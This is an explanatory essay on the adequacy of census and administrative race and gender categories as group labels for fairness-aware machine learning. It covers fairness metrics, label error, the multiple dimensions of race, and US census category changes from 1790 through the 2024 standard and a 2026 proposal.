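# Are census and administrative categories of race and gender adequate for fairness-aware machine learning?

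## Group labels in fairness work and what makes them adequate

Fairness-aware machine learning methods measure or reduce differences in how a model treats groups of people. These models approve loans, rank job applicants, score patients and predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Almost all of these methods need a group label for each person, which is the value in a dataset that places the person in a race, sex or gender group. Most group labels come from the state, through census boxes, employment reporting forms, police files and the sex field on identity documents.

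In the United States, legislatures and agencies such as the Census Bureau have long defined race in order to detect discrimination. Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature*, argue that part of this job has moved to the academics and engineers who build fairness methods. They read 60 papers on race and fairness from the 2018 to 2020 meetings of FAccT, a leading conference in the field. Abdu (2023), summarising the results, reports 14 different ways of dividing people by race. The most common was a Black/white split, and only about a fifth of the papers gave any reason for their choice. Abdu also found that the papers did not generally defer to the census. A fairness result therefore usually depends on decisions the government made when it created the record and on how the researcher later merged or dropped its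 categories.

### One model and ten applicants

Suppose a bank trains a model to decide on loans. It knows each applicant's income, debts and payment history, which together make up the features X. Y is 1 if the applicant would repay, Ŷ is 1 if the model approves the loan, and A is the group label. (A real bank never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid. The table supposes that it does.)

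| Applicant | Group, by own answer | Group, as a clerk recorded it | Would repay (Y) | Approved (Ŷ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | white | white | yes | yes |
| 2 | white | white | yes | yes |
| 3 | white | white | yes | yes |
| 4 | white | white | yes | yes |
| 5 | white | white | no | no |
| 6 | Black | Black | yes | yes |
| 7 | Black | Black | yes | yes |
| 8 | Black | white | yes | no |
| 9 | Black | Black | yes | no |
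| 10 | Black | Black | no | no |

The most obvious use for A is a fairness audit, which compares the model's decisions or errors across groups. A developer may also need the label during training, for instance to penalise the model when approval rates differ between groups. Another option is to leave the trained model unchanged and adjust its output. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, take the model's score and set a different cut-off for each group, sometimes with some randomisation, so that the error rates match. The developer needs the score, label and outcome of each case in a past sample to find the cut-offs, and the bank needs every new applicant's label to apply them. Some models also use A as an input, alongside income and debts. Because the label is used at so many points, *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is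 Incomplete?* (2025) warns that missing labels can change both the disparity an auditor reports and the remedy the auditor recommends.

A bank cannot avoid these problems by deleting the column of group labels, because other features, such as a postcode, can predict the deleted one, as Hardt and colleagues explain. Benthall and Haynes (2019) recount in *Racial categories in machine learning* that COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, did not take race as an input but still produced more false alarms for Black defendants than for white ones. Journalists could discover this disparity only because race was recorded in another file.

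### Two measures, and what one wrong label does to them

Demographic parity holds when the approval rate is the same in both groups:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = white) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = Black)

The demographic parity gap is the difference between the two groups' approval rates. By the applicants' own answers, the bank approves 4 of 5 white applicants and 2 of 5 Black applicants, so the gap is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, or 40 percentage points. Dividing the rates instead gives the impact ratio, 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. Carey and Wu (2022), in *The Fairness Field Guide*, connect this looser, ratio form of parity to the four-fifths rule in US disparate impact law, which sets the threshold at 0.8.

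Equal opportunity makes the same comparison among creditworthy applicants only:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = white, Y = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = Black, Y = 1)

The bank approves all 4 white applicants who would repay and 2 of the 4 Black applicants who would. The gap in approval rates between these two groups is 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5.

Hardt and colleagues prefer equal opportunity to demographic parity. They point out that a bank could satisfy demographic parity by approving the same percentage of each group, even if it chose qualified people in one and unqualified people in the other. And if repayment rates differ between the groups, even a model that predicts repayment perfectly will violate demographic parity. Equal opportunity avoids both problems, but it depends on an accurate record of Y, and that record can be skewed too, for example when arrests are used to measure crime. The measures can also disagree.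 Everyone the bank approved would repay, Black or white, so approval predicts repayment equally well in both groups. Statisticians call this predictive parity, and the bank satisfies it while failing equal opportunity by 50 points. When repayment rates differ between the groups, a model that approves some people who would repay and some who would not cannot have both equal error rates and predictive parity.

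If the auditor uses the clerk's column, only applicant 8 changes group, and the model and its loan decisions stay the same. The bank's approvals are now 4 of 6 people recorded as white and 2 of 4 recorded as Black, so the demographic parity gap drops from 40 percentage points to 17. The equal opportunity gap drops from 50 points to 13 (4 of 5 against 2 of 3). If the clerk had instead misrecorded applicant 7, whom the bank approved, the demographic parity gap would have grown to 58 points.

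With thousands of applicants, single mistakes matter less and the pattern of mistakes matters more. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) analyses the pattern for audits that estimate race from names and addresses, and finds that each group's estimated effect becomes a weighted mixture of the true effects of all the groups. The arithmetic for two groups is short. Suppose a share a of the people recorded as white are in truth Black, and a share b of those recorded as Black are in truth white. If the mistakes have nothing to do with the bank's decision within each true group, then

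recorded gap = (1 − a − b) × true gap.

When a and b are both 10%, a true gap of 40 points is measured as 32, and collecting more data does not correct the error. An auditor who knows a and b can recover the true gap by division. This correction fails if the labeling mistakes depend on the decision, for example because the clerk tends to write "white" for people who look prosperous.

### The several things that "race" can mean

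The formula requires each applicant to have a true group that more careful recording would have identified. This is doubtful for race. Roth (2016), in *The multiple dimensions of race*, distinguishes racial identity, self-classification, observed race, reflected race, phenotype and ancestry, and argues that scholars use the word "race" for all of them. These dimensions are correlated, but the choice among them can change how much inequality a researcher finds.

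A man with a Dominican mother and an Irish-American father might call himself Dominican when asked an open question, but tick "Hispanic" and "white" on a form that lacks that option. A police officer who stops him might record him as Black, and he might assume that most strangers would do the same. A landlord who knows him only as Mr Kelly on the telephone might expect a white tenant. His skin has a measurable shade, and a DNA test might report mostly European ancestry. A dataset with one race column will contain whichever of these its maker happened to collect, and none of them would be a clerical error.

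In *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020) object that fairness work treats race as a fixed attribute, and they adapt Roth's scheme for the field. For each dimension of race, they list how it is usually measured and which outcomes it may be suitable for studying. They leave out ancestry because geneticists and sociologists have criticised the use of "race" to describe it.

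| Dimension | Usual measurement | Examples of outcomes it may suit |
|---|---|---|
| Racial identity | An open question | Voting, social networks, attitudes |
| Self-classification | A tick-box question | Population change, disease rates |
| Observed race | Another person's classification | Discrimination, segregation, criminal justice |
| Reflected race | Asking what race most people take one to be | Perceived discrimination |
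| Phenotype | Skin colour, hair, facial features | Much the same as observed race |

Observed race can be based on appearance alone or on other cues as well. An officer watching traffic goes by appearance, while an employer also hears an accent and reads a surname, so the two may classify the same person differently. A researcher who uses self-classified race to study traffic stops, or a stranger's guess to study voting, may misjudge the size of the disparity even if the data contain no entry errors.

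For *In your own words*, Wang, Saperstein and Pierson (2026) asked 1,004 adults in the United States to describe their race, gender and sexual orientation in a few sentences, and then to compare that description with how others perceive them. In 64% of the responses about race, people reported a difference. This suggests that the mismatch is not rare, but the figure does not estimate the label error in a bank's files, because the researchers deliberately recruited extra members of minorities and counted any reported difference, however slight.

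Some auditors already specify which dimension of race their labels record. The race labels in *FairFace*, a set of face photographs, came from annotators looking at the pictures. *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (2025) therefore calls those labels "observed race" throughout, and states that they do not capture identity, self-classification, reflected race or phenotype. This clarification takes one paragraph and would improve most papers in the literature.

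### Sex and gender

The terms sex and gender also cover several different attributes. Hospital staff record a sex at birth, usually from anatomy. Legal sex is the marker on a passport or driving licence, which some governments allow people to change. Gender identity is a person's own sense of being a man, a woman, both or neither. Presentation, or gender expression, is what dress, hair and manner convey to other people. For most people these all match, but a trans woman may have "male" on her birth certificate, "female" on her licence and "male" in an old insurance file, while strangers take her for a woman.

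In the survey by Wang and colleagues, 39% of the responses about gender reported a difference between self-description and perception, again in a sample that over-represented minorities. Images provide the least information about gender. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), which labels the people in a very large collection of web images, covers only perceived gender because an image cannot establish a person's identity or biological sex. Visual cues are a poor guide even to perceived gender when there are more than two categories. In FACET, another image dataset, human annotators chose "nonbinary" for fewer than 1% of their gender labels.

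### Construct validity

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought to machine learning a vocabulary that social scientists use to describe the gap between a label and what it stands for. A construct is something an analyst wants to know about but cannot observe directly, such as a patient's need for care, so the analyst chooses a procedure that turns observable facts into a number or a category. Construct validity is the degree to which the procedure captures the construct. One of the paper's examples is a set of hospital models that used the cost of care as a measure of need. Because Black patients had less access to treatment, their care cost less than that of white patients with the same needs, and fewer of them got extra help as a result.

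Jacobs and Wallach split validity into seven aspects, of which three matter most for group labels. Content validity concerns whether the measure covers the whole construct and, where people disagree about what the construct is, whether the analyst has stated which understanding the measure follows. Convergent validity concerns whether the measure agrees with other measures of the same thing, such as a clerk's entry with the applicant's own answer. This check can mislead, because two databases that both copied the clerk's entry will agree perfectly even if the entry is wrong. Consequential validity concerns what happens when people act on the measurement. For example, a website that requires users to pick "Male" or "Female" before opening an account shuts out anyone who will pick neither. Validity comes in degrees and is never settled for good, and the analyst has to argue for it.

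They treat race and gender as contested constructs, say people should ideally report their own, and warn that inferring them from other data is likely to do harm even when the analyst is careful. That advice is in tension with Roth's scheme. If a doorman turns customers away because of how they look, the race they report is the wrong variable, even if they report it sincerely. Self-identification is still the better default because it avoids recording a stranger's guess as someone's identity, and because most loan and hiring models use data from forms, where nobody sees the applicant's face. But where the harm depends on what somebody saw, an auditor also needs observed race and should label it as observed.

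### Four questions to put to a label

One can find most problems with a group label by asking who assigned it, how fine and stable its categories are, and who is missing.

Who assigned the label largely determines which dimension of race or gender it captures. Benthall and Haynes criticize fairness researchers for taking the label column A as given and rarely examining how its values were assigned. They want analysts to examine how racial statistics are made as sceptically as they examine the algorithm.

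Coarse categories can hide a gap completely. If a bank approves 80% of applicants in one half of a broad category and 40% in the other half, the category as a whole shows 60%, and an auditor who compares it with another group at 60% reports no difference. Choices about data and groups also affect which model looks fairest. Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, looked at nine papers that used the same Portuguese bank's marketing data. They found seven different combinations of data version, protected attribute and rule for dividing that attribute into groups, and ranked 13 models under each. The rankings by predictive performance stayed similar, with a mean correlation of 0.75, but the rankings by fairness had a mean correlation of 0.04, close to chance. Some of this is unsurprising because the papers used different protected attributes (age, job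 and marital status), and a model can be fair by age and unfair by marital status. The practical problem is that readers would assume all nine papers had tested fairness on the same data.

Finer categories are not always better either. Wang and colleagues used software to find 26 recurring themes in people's accounts of their race, and the standard categories accounted for little of the variation in most of them (a median of 15%). But the survey had invited people to write about customs, language and family, and a lending auditor does not need details such as what people cook. Finer categories also create smaller groups, whose approval rates are less stable. In a group of ten, one decision changes the rate by 10 percentage points.

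Stability is harder to judge. A label may change from one year to the next because the measurement is unreliable, or because the person or the category has changed. Hanna and colleagues cite research in which people's racial self-identification was affected by their arrest records and class position. This complicates an audit of a criminal risk score, since an arrest may have helped to produce the label that the auditor uses to check whether arrests fall unequally.

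People are left out of the data when a form has no category for them, when they leave the question blank, or when a researcher deletes them. Deletion by researchers is common. The public COMPAS dataset has six race values, and Simson and colleagues found 59 papers that used it and described their handling of race well enough to trace. One paper kept all six values, 38 dropped some groups, and 20 merged groups. Of the 59, 53 ended up with two groups. Only the paper that kept all six values retained Asian and Native American defendants as separate groups. Researchers usually cite sample size as the reason, and Simson and colleagues agree that results for small groups are unstable, but they recommend publishing those results with their uncertainty instead of deleting the people.

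### Adequate for what?

A label can be adequate for one purpose and useless for another. For legal compliance, the right label is the one specified in the rule. An employer required to report by the federal race standard, the minimum set of categories for US federal data, must use those categories even if sociologists object to them, and regulators can then compare employers. According to the comparison of anti-discrimination law by Simson and colleagues, US fair lending rules list sex and gender identity, while EU hiring rules list sex, gender and gender reassignment, so a two-valued sex field covers only part of either list.

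To discover harm, an auditor needs labels that reflect how the harm occurs and categories fine enough to show it. Not every person's label has to be correct, because the auditor only needs group rates. An auditor can therefore use a sample of volunteers who identify themselves, or labels with known error rates. However, the auditor cannot recover a group afterwards if nobody recorded it.

Errors in group labels matter more when training or adjusting a model, because the label can then decide what happens to an individual. Suppose the bank equalises its error rates with separate cut-offs, 640 points for white applicants and 600 for Black applicants, and applicant 8 scores 620. The applicant identifies as Black but the clerk recorded white, so the bank refuses a loan it should approve. An auditor who uses the clerk's entries will count that refusal as a correct application of the fairness rule.

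## The United States race standard and the 2020 census

An auditor who takes group labels from an American form is usually using categories that federal officials chose. The government has asked about race in every census since the first in 1790, but has changed how it asks each time. In *Measuring the Racial and Ethnic Composition and Diversity of the United States*, Jensen and Jones of the Census Bureau trace these changes. The reasons they give have more to do with slavery, immigration, new states and civil rights law than with any theory of what race is.

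### From census takers to self-identification

In 1790 officials counted free white people, all other free persons, and slaves. States gained seats in the House of Representatives for three-fifths of their enslaved population, so the count had to separate enslaved people from everyone else. Officials added "free colored persons" in 1820 as the free Black population grew. They then tried to record degrees of descent, adding "mulatto" in 1850 and, in 1890, "quadroon" and "octoroon" for people with one Black grandparent or great-grandparent. Census takers mostly judged race by appearance, which is not a reliable guide to ancestry that distant, and officials dropped the last two terms after a single census because they did not trust the data. In 1930 they instructed census takers to follow the "one-drop" rule, under which any Black ancestry made a person Black, so someone recorded as an octoroon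 in 1890 could be recorded as a Negro in 1930.

Jensen and Jones think these mixed categories were meant to exclude people. Officials also recorded fractions of American Indian ancestry in 1900, but Jensen and Jones think the purpose there was to measure assimilation and ultimately to erase the group.

Most other additions followed migration or a change of borders. "Chinese" appeared in 1870 after several decades of immigration from China. "Japanese" came in 1890, when more people were arriving from Japan because Congress had restricted immigration from China. "Filipino", "Hindu" and "Korean" followed in 1920. The bureau dropped "Hindu" and "Korean" in 1950 and brought "Korean" back in 1970. "Hawaiian", "Part-Hawaiian", "Eskimo" and "Aleut" date from 1960, the first census after Hawaii and Alaska became states.

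The census listed "Mexican" as a race only in 1930. Jensen and Jones do not explain why the category was added then, 82 years after the United States annexed a large part of Mexico in 1848. In 1980, the form that went to everyone included "Mexican" again, this time as a type of Hispanic origin.

The move to mailed forms was a bigger change. The bureau first relied mainly on them in 1960, according to Jensen and Jones, and *The Multiracial Complication* (Starr and Pao, 2024) dates the full adoption of the mail-in census to 1970. Once households filled in their own forms, the census recorded self-classification (or classification by whichever household member completed the form) instead of observed race. A series that runs across the 1960s therefore compares two of Roth's dimensions of race, even where the category name stayed the same.

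### The standard of 1977 and its revision in 1997

By the 1970s federal agencies had new duties to enforce civil rights laws, and they needed race data that matched across agencies. In 1977 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House agency that oversees federal statistics, issued the federal race standard, Statistical Policy Directive No. 15. Its first version had four races (American Indian or Alaskan Native, Asian or Pacific Islander, Black, and white) and two separate ethnicities (of Hispanic origin or not), so Hispanic people could be of any race. The Census Bureau had asked a sample of households about Hispanic origin in 1970, and from 1980 it asked everyone.

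The first version of the standard allowed one race per person. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026), agencies were to classify people of mixed descent using "the category which most closely reflects the individual's recognition in his community", which is close to reflected race. So in 1980 people chose their own answers on the census, while the standard behind it still relied on how their community saw them.

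The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has never presented the categories as science. In the 1977 preamble, quoted by Starr and Pao, OMB warned readers not to interpret them as "scientific or anthropological in nature". In the current version, OMB (2024) calls them "sociopolitical constructs" and says it is not trying to define race biologically or genetically. This is not a defect for an audit of discrimination, because people who discriminate also act on social categories, but an auditor cannot cite the standard as proof that these are the right groups to compare.

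In 1997 OMB let people choose more than one race. Starr and Pao trace the change to a movement of only a few thousand people, led mostly by white women with Black husbands who did not want to assign their children to one parent's race. Newt Gingrich and other Republicans supported them. Civil rights groups objected at first because they feared that a multiracial box would reduce the minority counts and weaken enforcement. Officials compromised by leaving out the multiracial box but letting people mark one or more races. For legal purposes, agencies would count anyone who marked white and one minority race as a member of the minority.

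The compromise had little effect at first because only about 2% of the population marked more than one race in 2000. Kenneth Prewitt, a former director of the bureau, wrote in 2005 that it would not disrupt anything until that share reached about 10%.

OMB also separated Pacific Islanders from Asians in 1997 and made self-identification the preferred method, except where observation is "more practical", as it is in police stops.

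The census includes a category that the standard lacks, "Some Other Race", which Congress has required the bureau to offer since 2005. It is mainly for Hispanic people who do not identify with the other categories. In 2020, 15.1% of the population reported it, alone or with another race, making it the second-largest race group after white. Nearly all of these people were Hispanic. Much of the increase in the multiracial population in 2020 came from people who reported "Some Other Race" together with another race.

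### Coding an answer in 2010 and in 2020

The 2010 census counted about 9 million people of two or more races, or 2.9% of the population. In 2019, the American Community Survey (ACS), the Census Bureau's large yearly sample survey, put the share at 3.4%. The 2020 census counted 33.8 million, or 10.2%, which newspapers reported as a multiracial boom. Births and immigration could not plausibly have tripled the share in a year.

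The U.S. Census Bureau's *Improvements to the 2020 Census Race and Hispanic Origin Question Designs* (2021) describes changes to the form and to the treatment of the answers. In 2010 the "White" and "Black" boxes had no write-in line. In 2020 both had a line and six examples, and the instruction at the top asked people to mark one or more boxes "AND print origins". People who considered themselves to be of one race now also supplied their origins.

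The bureau also kept more of what people wrote. Its systems captured the first 30 characters of a written answer in 2010 and the first 200 in 2020. Coders, who turn written answers into numbers, could assign two codes per line in 2010 and six in 2020. When someone listed more than two groups on a race line in 2010, coders had to choose, and they put race groups ahead of Hispanic ones. In 2020 they coded from left to right. They also used one list of codes for the race and Hispanic questions instead of two, which made an origin such as "Cuban" easy to code in answers to either question.

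Then the bureau sorts the codes into races. Because Hispanic is not a race under the 1997 standard, the bureau classifies a Hispanic origin written on a race line as Some Other Race.

A respondent might leave every race box blank and write "Dominican, Pakistani, Thai and Nigerian" on the bottom line of the race question.

| Step | 2010 rules | 2020 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Text captured | DOMINICAN, PAKISTANI, THAI AND (30 characters) | The whole answer (39 characters) |
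| Groups coded | Pakistani, Thai | Dominican, Pakistani, Thai, Nigerian |
| Races after sorting | Asian | Some Other Race, Asian, Black |
| Place in the totals | One race | Two or more races |

In 2010 the character limit would have removed "Nigerian", and the priority for race groups would have removed "Dominican". The bureau would have classified Daniel as Asian alone, for reasons unrelated to how he sees himself. The new rules are an improvement for an answer like his, because the written text is all the bureau has.

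In 2020 the bureau used written answers to change the recorded race of some people who had already ticked a box. Starr and Pao give the example of a person who ticks only "White" and writes that one of her origins is Argentina. In 2010 she would have been recorded as white. In 2020 the bureau's algorithm did not classify Argentina as a white origin, so it recorded her as white and Some Other Race. A person who ticked only "Black" and wrote "Dominican Republic" was also recorded as multiracial. Someone who ticked "White" and wrote "South African" was recorded as white and Black, although most South Africans in the United States are white. The bureau also recorded people as Hispanic if they named a Latin American origin under race, even if they had said they were not Hispanic.

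### How much of the rise came from the method

Starr and Pao call the boom "largely" a statistical illusion. They cannot say how many people the algorithm reclassified, because the bureau has published neither the 2020 results under the 2010 rules nor the full answers needed to calculate them. They base their argument on several patterns in the published numbers.

The age pattern makes it unlikely that more mixed marriages or changing attitudes caused the rise in the 2020 multiracial count. Either cause should have produced the steepest growth among the young, as happened between 2000 and 2010. Instead, the count grew by almost 700% among people aged 65 and over and by more than 450% among those aged 45 to 64, with smaller increases at younger ages.

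The rise was also concentrated among Hispanics, whose multiracial population grew from 3.0 million to 20.3 million. That increase of 17.3 million was about 70% of the national increase. Among non-Hispanic people, the largest increase was in the combination of white and American Indian, which grew by 2.3 million. A person who ticked "White" and wrote "English, German, Cherokee" fell into this group.

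The ACS provides a closer comparison, because the bureau changed its methods there too and the 2019 and 2021 surveys are only two years apart. Over those two years, the number of Hispanics counted as white alone fell by around two-thirds, while the number counted as white and Some Other Race grew about eightfold. Among people with Kenyan, South African or Zimbabwean ancestry, far fewer were counted as white alone and far more as Black and white. These African groups are small, but they are a good test of the new methods' effect because white Zimbabweans are unlikely to have begun identifying as Black in 2020.

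The size of the effect can be estimated roughly from the ACS share. If 3.4% of the 331.4 million people in the 2020 census had been multiracial, the multiracial count would have been about 11 million. The census counted about 22 million more than that, probably because of the new form and coding. This figure is a difference between two surveys, not a tally of recoded individuals, and it includes people who regard themselves as mixed but had never had the space to write so.

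*Rise of Multiracials* supports a mixed explanation. The study follows birth cohorts (people born in the same years), on the reasoning that multiracial identification should stay fairly stable within a cohort and rise from each cohort to the next. It finds this natural growth, particularly among Asian and Black people, and then a spike between 2010 and 2020 among Hispanics who chose Some Other Race.

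The Census Bureau does not deny that its methods raised the count, and wrote in 2021 that any differences users saw from other data would mainly reflect the question design and coding. But it disputes the word "illusion". In a statement to the Associated Press, carried by Newsday, the bureau said that millions more people gave multiple responses to the race question than in 2010, and that the results show the complex way people identify.

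Both sides therefore agree on the mechanism but disagree about whether a written origin is a statement of race. Starr and Pao argue that it is often a statement of ancestry, perhaps distant, and that a national origin does not imply a race. They add that the bureau declared in 1994 that its race data reflect the race with which people "most closely identify". Their argument is stronger on this point, because the form asked people to print origins, and people who did so could not have known that the bureau would use the answer to override the box they ticked. A fairness researcher who describes the 2020 race variable as self-identification is wrong about an unknown but large number of people, whose label is partly inferred from their ancestry.

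The inference can also affect civil rights enforcement. The algorithm would classify a white immigrant who ticked one box and wrote "South African" as both white and Black, and under the compromise of 1997 that person would then count as Black for legal purposes. Starr and Pao warn that this reclassification could cause problems when officials draw electoral districts or set benchmarks for employers.

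### The same people in 2000 and 2010

Even with a stable question, some people change their answers. *America's Churning Races* (Liebler, Rastogi and colleagues, 2014) compared individuals' answers in the 2000 and 2010 censuses, using confidential bureau files that link the two. After exclusions, the comparison covered about 162 million people, more than half the population. About 9.8 million of them, or 6%, gave a different race or Hispanic origin in 2010. The linked group is not representative of the country, so the 6% describes only the people in the files.

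Answers were fairly consistent among people who were not Hispanic and reported a single race of white, Black or Asian, and most people who reported being Hispanic did so again. Race responses changed most among American Indians and Alaska Natives, Pacific Islanders, people who reported several races, and Hispanics. People switched from one race to several, from several to one, and from one single race to another.

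Much of this movement may come from people whose answer depends on the day, the wording or who is filling in the form, rather than from people changing their identity over a decade. When the bureau re-interviewed households soon after each census, 4% of people gave a different race in 1990, 8% in 2000 and 6% in 2010. These rates are about as large as the change over ten years in the linked files, though they cover different people and questions. Liebler and colleagues also cite a survey from later in 2000 that tried to reach the same respondents as the census. About 97 to 98% of white, Black and Asian people gave the same answer again, compared with about 40% of those who had reported several races. In another survey, 12% of adolescents reported one race at home and a different one at school.

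For many groups, about as many people entered as left, so a yearly report of group sizes would not have shown the turnover in membership. That turnover can still change each group's rates. Liebler and colleagues point out that when a well-educated person moves from group A to group B, the average education of B rises and A's falls, although no individual's education has changed. A borrower with a good payment record who changes groups has the same effect on approval rates.

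An auditor can ignore this for most comparisons between Black and white applicants, but for American Indian or multiracial applicants it causes serious label error, and the simple correction for mislabelled groups does not apply.

When people did not answer in 2020, the Census Bureau could fill in their race from their answers to an earlier census or ACS, or from other administrative records. Jensen and Jones report that earlier answers supplied the race of 3.2% of the population, and other administrative records supplied it for another 1.5%. They caution that the bureau may have matched the wrong person, that the person's answer may have changed since, and that the earlier answer was to an older version of the question.

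### The 2024 standard

OMB revised the standard again in March 2024. The revision replaces the separate questions on race and ethnicity with one, "What is your race and/or ethnicity?", which has seven categories of equal standing. These now include Hispanic or Latino and a new category, Middle Eastern or North African (MENA), for a group that agencies had counted as white. People may select one or more categories, and someone who selects only "Hispanic or Latino" need not name a race as well. Agencies must also collect more detail within each category, such as Lebanese or Egyptian within MENA, unless OMB accepts that the burden or the risk to privacy outweighs the benefit. They need only the seven categories when an official records race by observation.

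OMB merged the questions mainly because separate questions on race and ethnicity no longer worked for Hispanic respondents. In 2020, 43.5% of them, over 23 million people, either gave no race or were counted only as Some Other Race. OMB had already considered a MENA category in 1997 but found no agreement on how to define the group. By 2024 nearly all the public comments on the subject were in favour, and many commenters said the white category did not reflect the lives of the people it covered.

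Most of the evidence came from the 2015 National Content Test, in which the bureau sent different versions of the questions to a nationally representative sample of 1.2 million homes. It then conducted second interviews in about 75,000 cases to find out how people understood the questions and preferred to identify. According to figures that Starr and Pao take from the test report, the combined question reduced the share of respondents who were Some Other Race, alone or in combination, from 10.2% to 1.5%. The white share, alone or in combination, fell only from 78.6% to 75.2%, and the Black share from 8.3% to 8.1%.

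The change was much larger among Hispanics. About 70% chose only Hispanic, and 19% identified as white alone, compared with about half under the separate questions.

This result worried Afro-Latino groups, who expected people to tick only Hispanic and so be left out of the Black count. In the test, the combined version with detailed boxes instead produced a slightly higher Afro-Latino estimate than the separate questions. But in follow-up interviews, about half the Afro-Latino participants ticked only Hispanic, although they had ticked both Hispanic and Black when they signed up. The Office of Management and Budget accepts that the problem needs more research. A large test is better evidence on totals than interviews, but the interviews suggest that the total may depend heavily on how the form prompts people.

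Small changes in wording affect how people answer. OMB's advisers wanted to add the sentence "Note, you may report more than one group" to encourage multiple answers, but a later test found that it sharply reduced them, and OMB left it out. The boundary of the MENA category is also hard to draw from geography alone. Some commenters asked OMB to include Armenians, Somalis and Sudanese, but in the 2015 test most people from these groups did not choose MENA when it was offered.

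The standard remains in force, but agencies are adopting it slowly. In September 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) moved the deadline for converting existing forms from March 2029 to September 2029 and gave agencies until March 2026 to submit their conversion plans. In March 2026 it postponed the deadline for those plans by another year. By then, Mark Calabria, the government's chief statistician, had announced a review of the 2024 changes and of how OMB approved them, according to Michigan Public's *Trump official signals potential rollback of changes to census racial categories*. He said it was too early to predict the outcome.

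Coritz and Marks wrote in *Census Bureau Seeks Public Comment on Proposed Updates* (2024) that the bureau would use the combined question in the ACS and the 2030 census. The bureau has since dropped the question from the 2027 ACS, and its proposed rule, *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026), would remove race from the 2030 census form. Federal datasets will therefore use a mix of the 1997 and 2024 formats for several years, and a researcher who combines two datasets needs to check which format each one uses.

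### Monitoring a model across a change of categories

Suppose the bank from the earlier example uses the census wording to ask about race and copies the bureau's coding. In the first year, under the old form, 900 applicants count as white. The model approves 80% of the 750 who are not Hispanic and 50% of the 150 who are. In the second year, the applicants and the model's decisions are the same, but the form has a line for origins. Two-thirds of the Hispanic white applicants write down a Latin American country, and the bank's software reclassifies them as "two or more races".

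| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants approved | 675 of 900 (75%) | 625 of 800 (78%) |
| Black applicants approved | 305 of 500 (61%) | 305 of 500 (61%) |
| Applicants of two or more races approved | none recorded | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Impact ratio, Black to white | 0.81 | 0.78 |

The bank has fallen below the four-fifths threshold, and its demographic parity gap between white and Black applicants has grown from 14 points to 17, although none of its decisions changed. A compliance officer who sees only the yearly figures might retrain the model to fix a deterioration that never happened. If the applicants who left the white group had instead been approved more often than those who stayed, the new labels could hide a real deterioration.

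The second year's data are still useful, because the broad white category had hidden the low approval rate among Hispanic white applicants. But the new label is misleading. An auditor would look for discrimination against people of mixed race, when most of those affected are Hispanics who ticked one box. If the bank sets a separate cut-off for each group, the 100 relabelled applicants also face a new cut-off, even though their incomes and debts have not changed.

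The break in the census data can affect even a bank that records race in its own way if the bank uses census benchmarks, for example to compare its applicants with the local population. *New York City's Burgeoning Multiracial Population* (2023) reports that the city's Black population fell by 84,400 between 2010 and 2020. It attributes part of the multiracial growth that contributed to such shifts to the new questionnaire. An employer whose share of Black applicants held steady over the decade would seem to have improved against that benchmark. The ACS has the same break in 2020, and the U.S. Census Bureau's *Improvements to the Race Question* (2021) advises caution in comparisons with earlier years.

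The best protection is to store what people ticked and wrote separately from the codes. The bank could then apply the old rules to the second year's answers, get 0.81 again and conclude that only the labels had changed. It should publish results under both sets of rules for at least one year. The Census Bureau issued a table that matches its 2010 codes to its 2020 codes, but users of its data cannot run this check without race counts under the old procedure.

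An auditor who has only the final categories can merge them but cannot split them. To compare 2024-style data with older files, she can put the MENA group back into the white category and lose little except the detail. She cannot do the reverse, because she cannot tell from an old record marked "white" whether the person was Lebanese or Norwegian. The Hispanic category is harder to convert in both directions. The 70% of Hispanics who tick nothing else have no race to enter in the old format. Statisticians can estimate one from a sample of people who have answered both versions, a method called bridging. This yields only a probability for each person, so it suits audits better than decisions about individual applicants.

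## The 2030 census proposal to stop asking about race

On 10 September 2026 the Census Bureau proposed dropping the race question from the census. Its trial census in Alabama and South Carolina, which ran until the end of August, still used the 2020 race questions, according to Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census*.

The proposed rule has two parts, and the bureau could adopt either one alone. One would exclude noncitizens without a green card from the count used to divide House seats among the states. The other would bar questions about race, ethnicity and sexual orientation from the census form and any other form used for the count. The census has never asked directly about sexual orientation, so in practice the second part would remove the questions about race and ethnicity.

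The new residence criteria and the ban on race questions would both enter the Code of Federal Regulations, the permanent collection of federal rules. *Proposed Rule on the 2030 Census* (2026), an analysis by the National Association of Counties (NACo), points out that this would make the residence criteria harder to change for later censuses. The ban would also be harder to reverse, since a later administration would need a new regulation to lift it.

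Under the proposal, the federal government could still ask about race in the ACS and other surveys, and the bureau could take race data from existing government records. The proposal would not affect the race box on a bank's application form, but a separate federal proposal would end the reports employers file on the race and sex of their staff.

### The bureau's reasons

The U.S. Census Bureau argues mainly that the census has one constitutional purpose, to apportion House seats, and that the count "should be colorblind" and free of questions about "immaterial personal characteristics, such as race". It also argues on practical grounds that a shorter form could encourage more people to respond and that greater use of existing records would reduce the need to ask (summarised in Contreras, 2026, *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline*).

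The constitutional argument is correct about apportionment, which has not depended on race since the end of slavery. But governments also use census race counts to draw voting districts and enforce civil rights law, and the argument includes no account of how they would do this without the counts.

The practical argument depends on how many more households would answer a form without a race question. In their joint comment on the rule, the Population Association of America and Association of Population Centers (2026), which represent demographers, doubt that the gain would be large, because the census form is already extremely short and the bureau has not historically required people to answer every question. The bureau could measure the gain by sending forms with and without the race question to random samples of homes, as it did in 2015 to test the combined race and ethnicity question.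 The 2026 trial cannot measure it because its census form kept the race questions.

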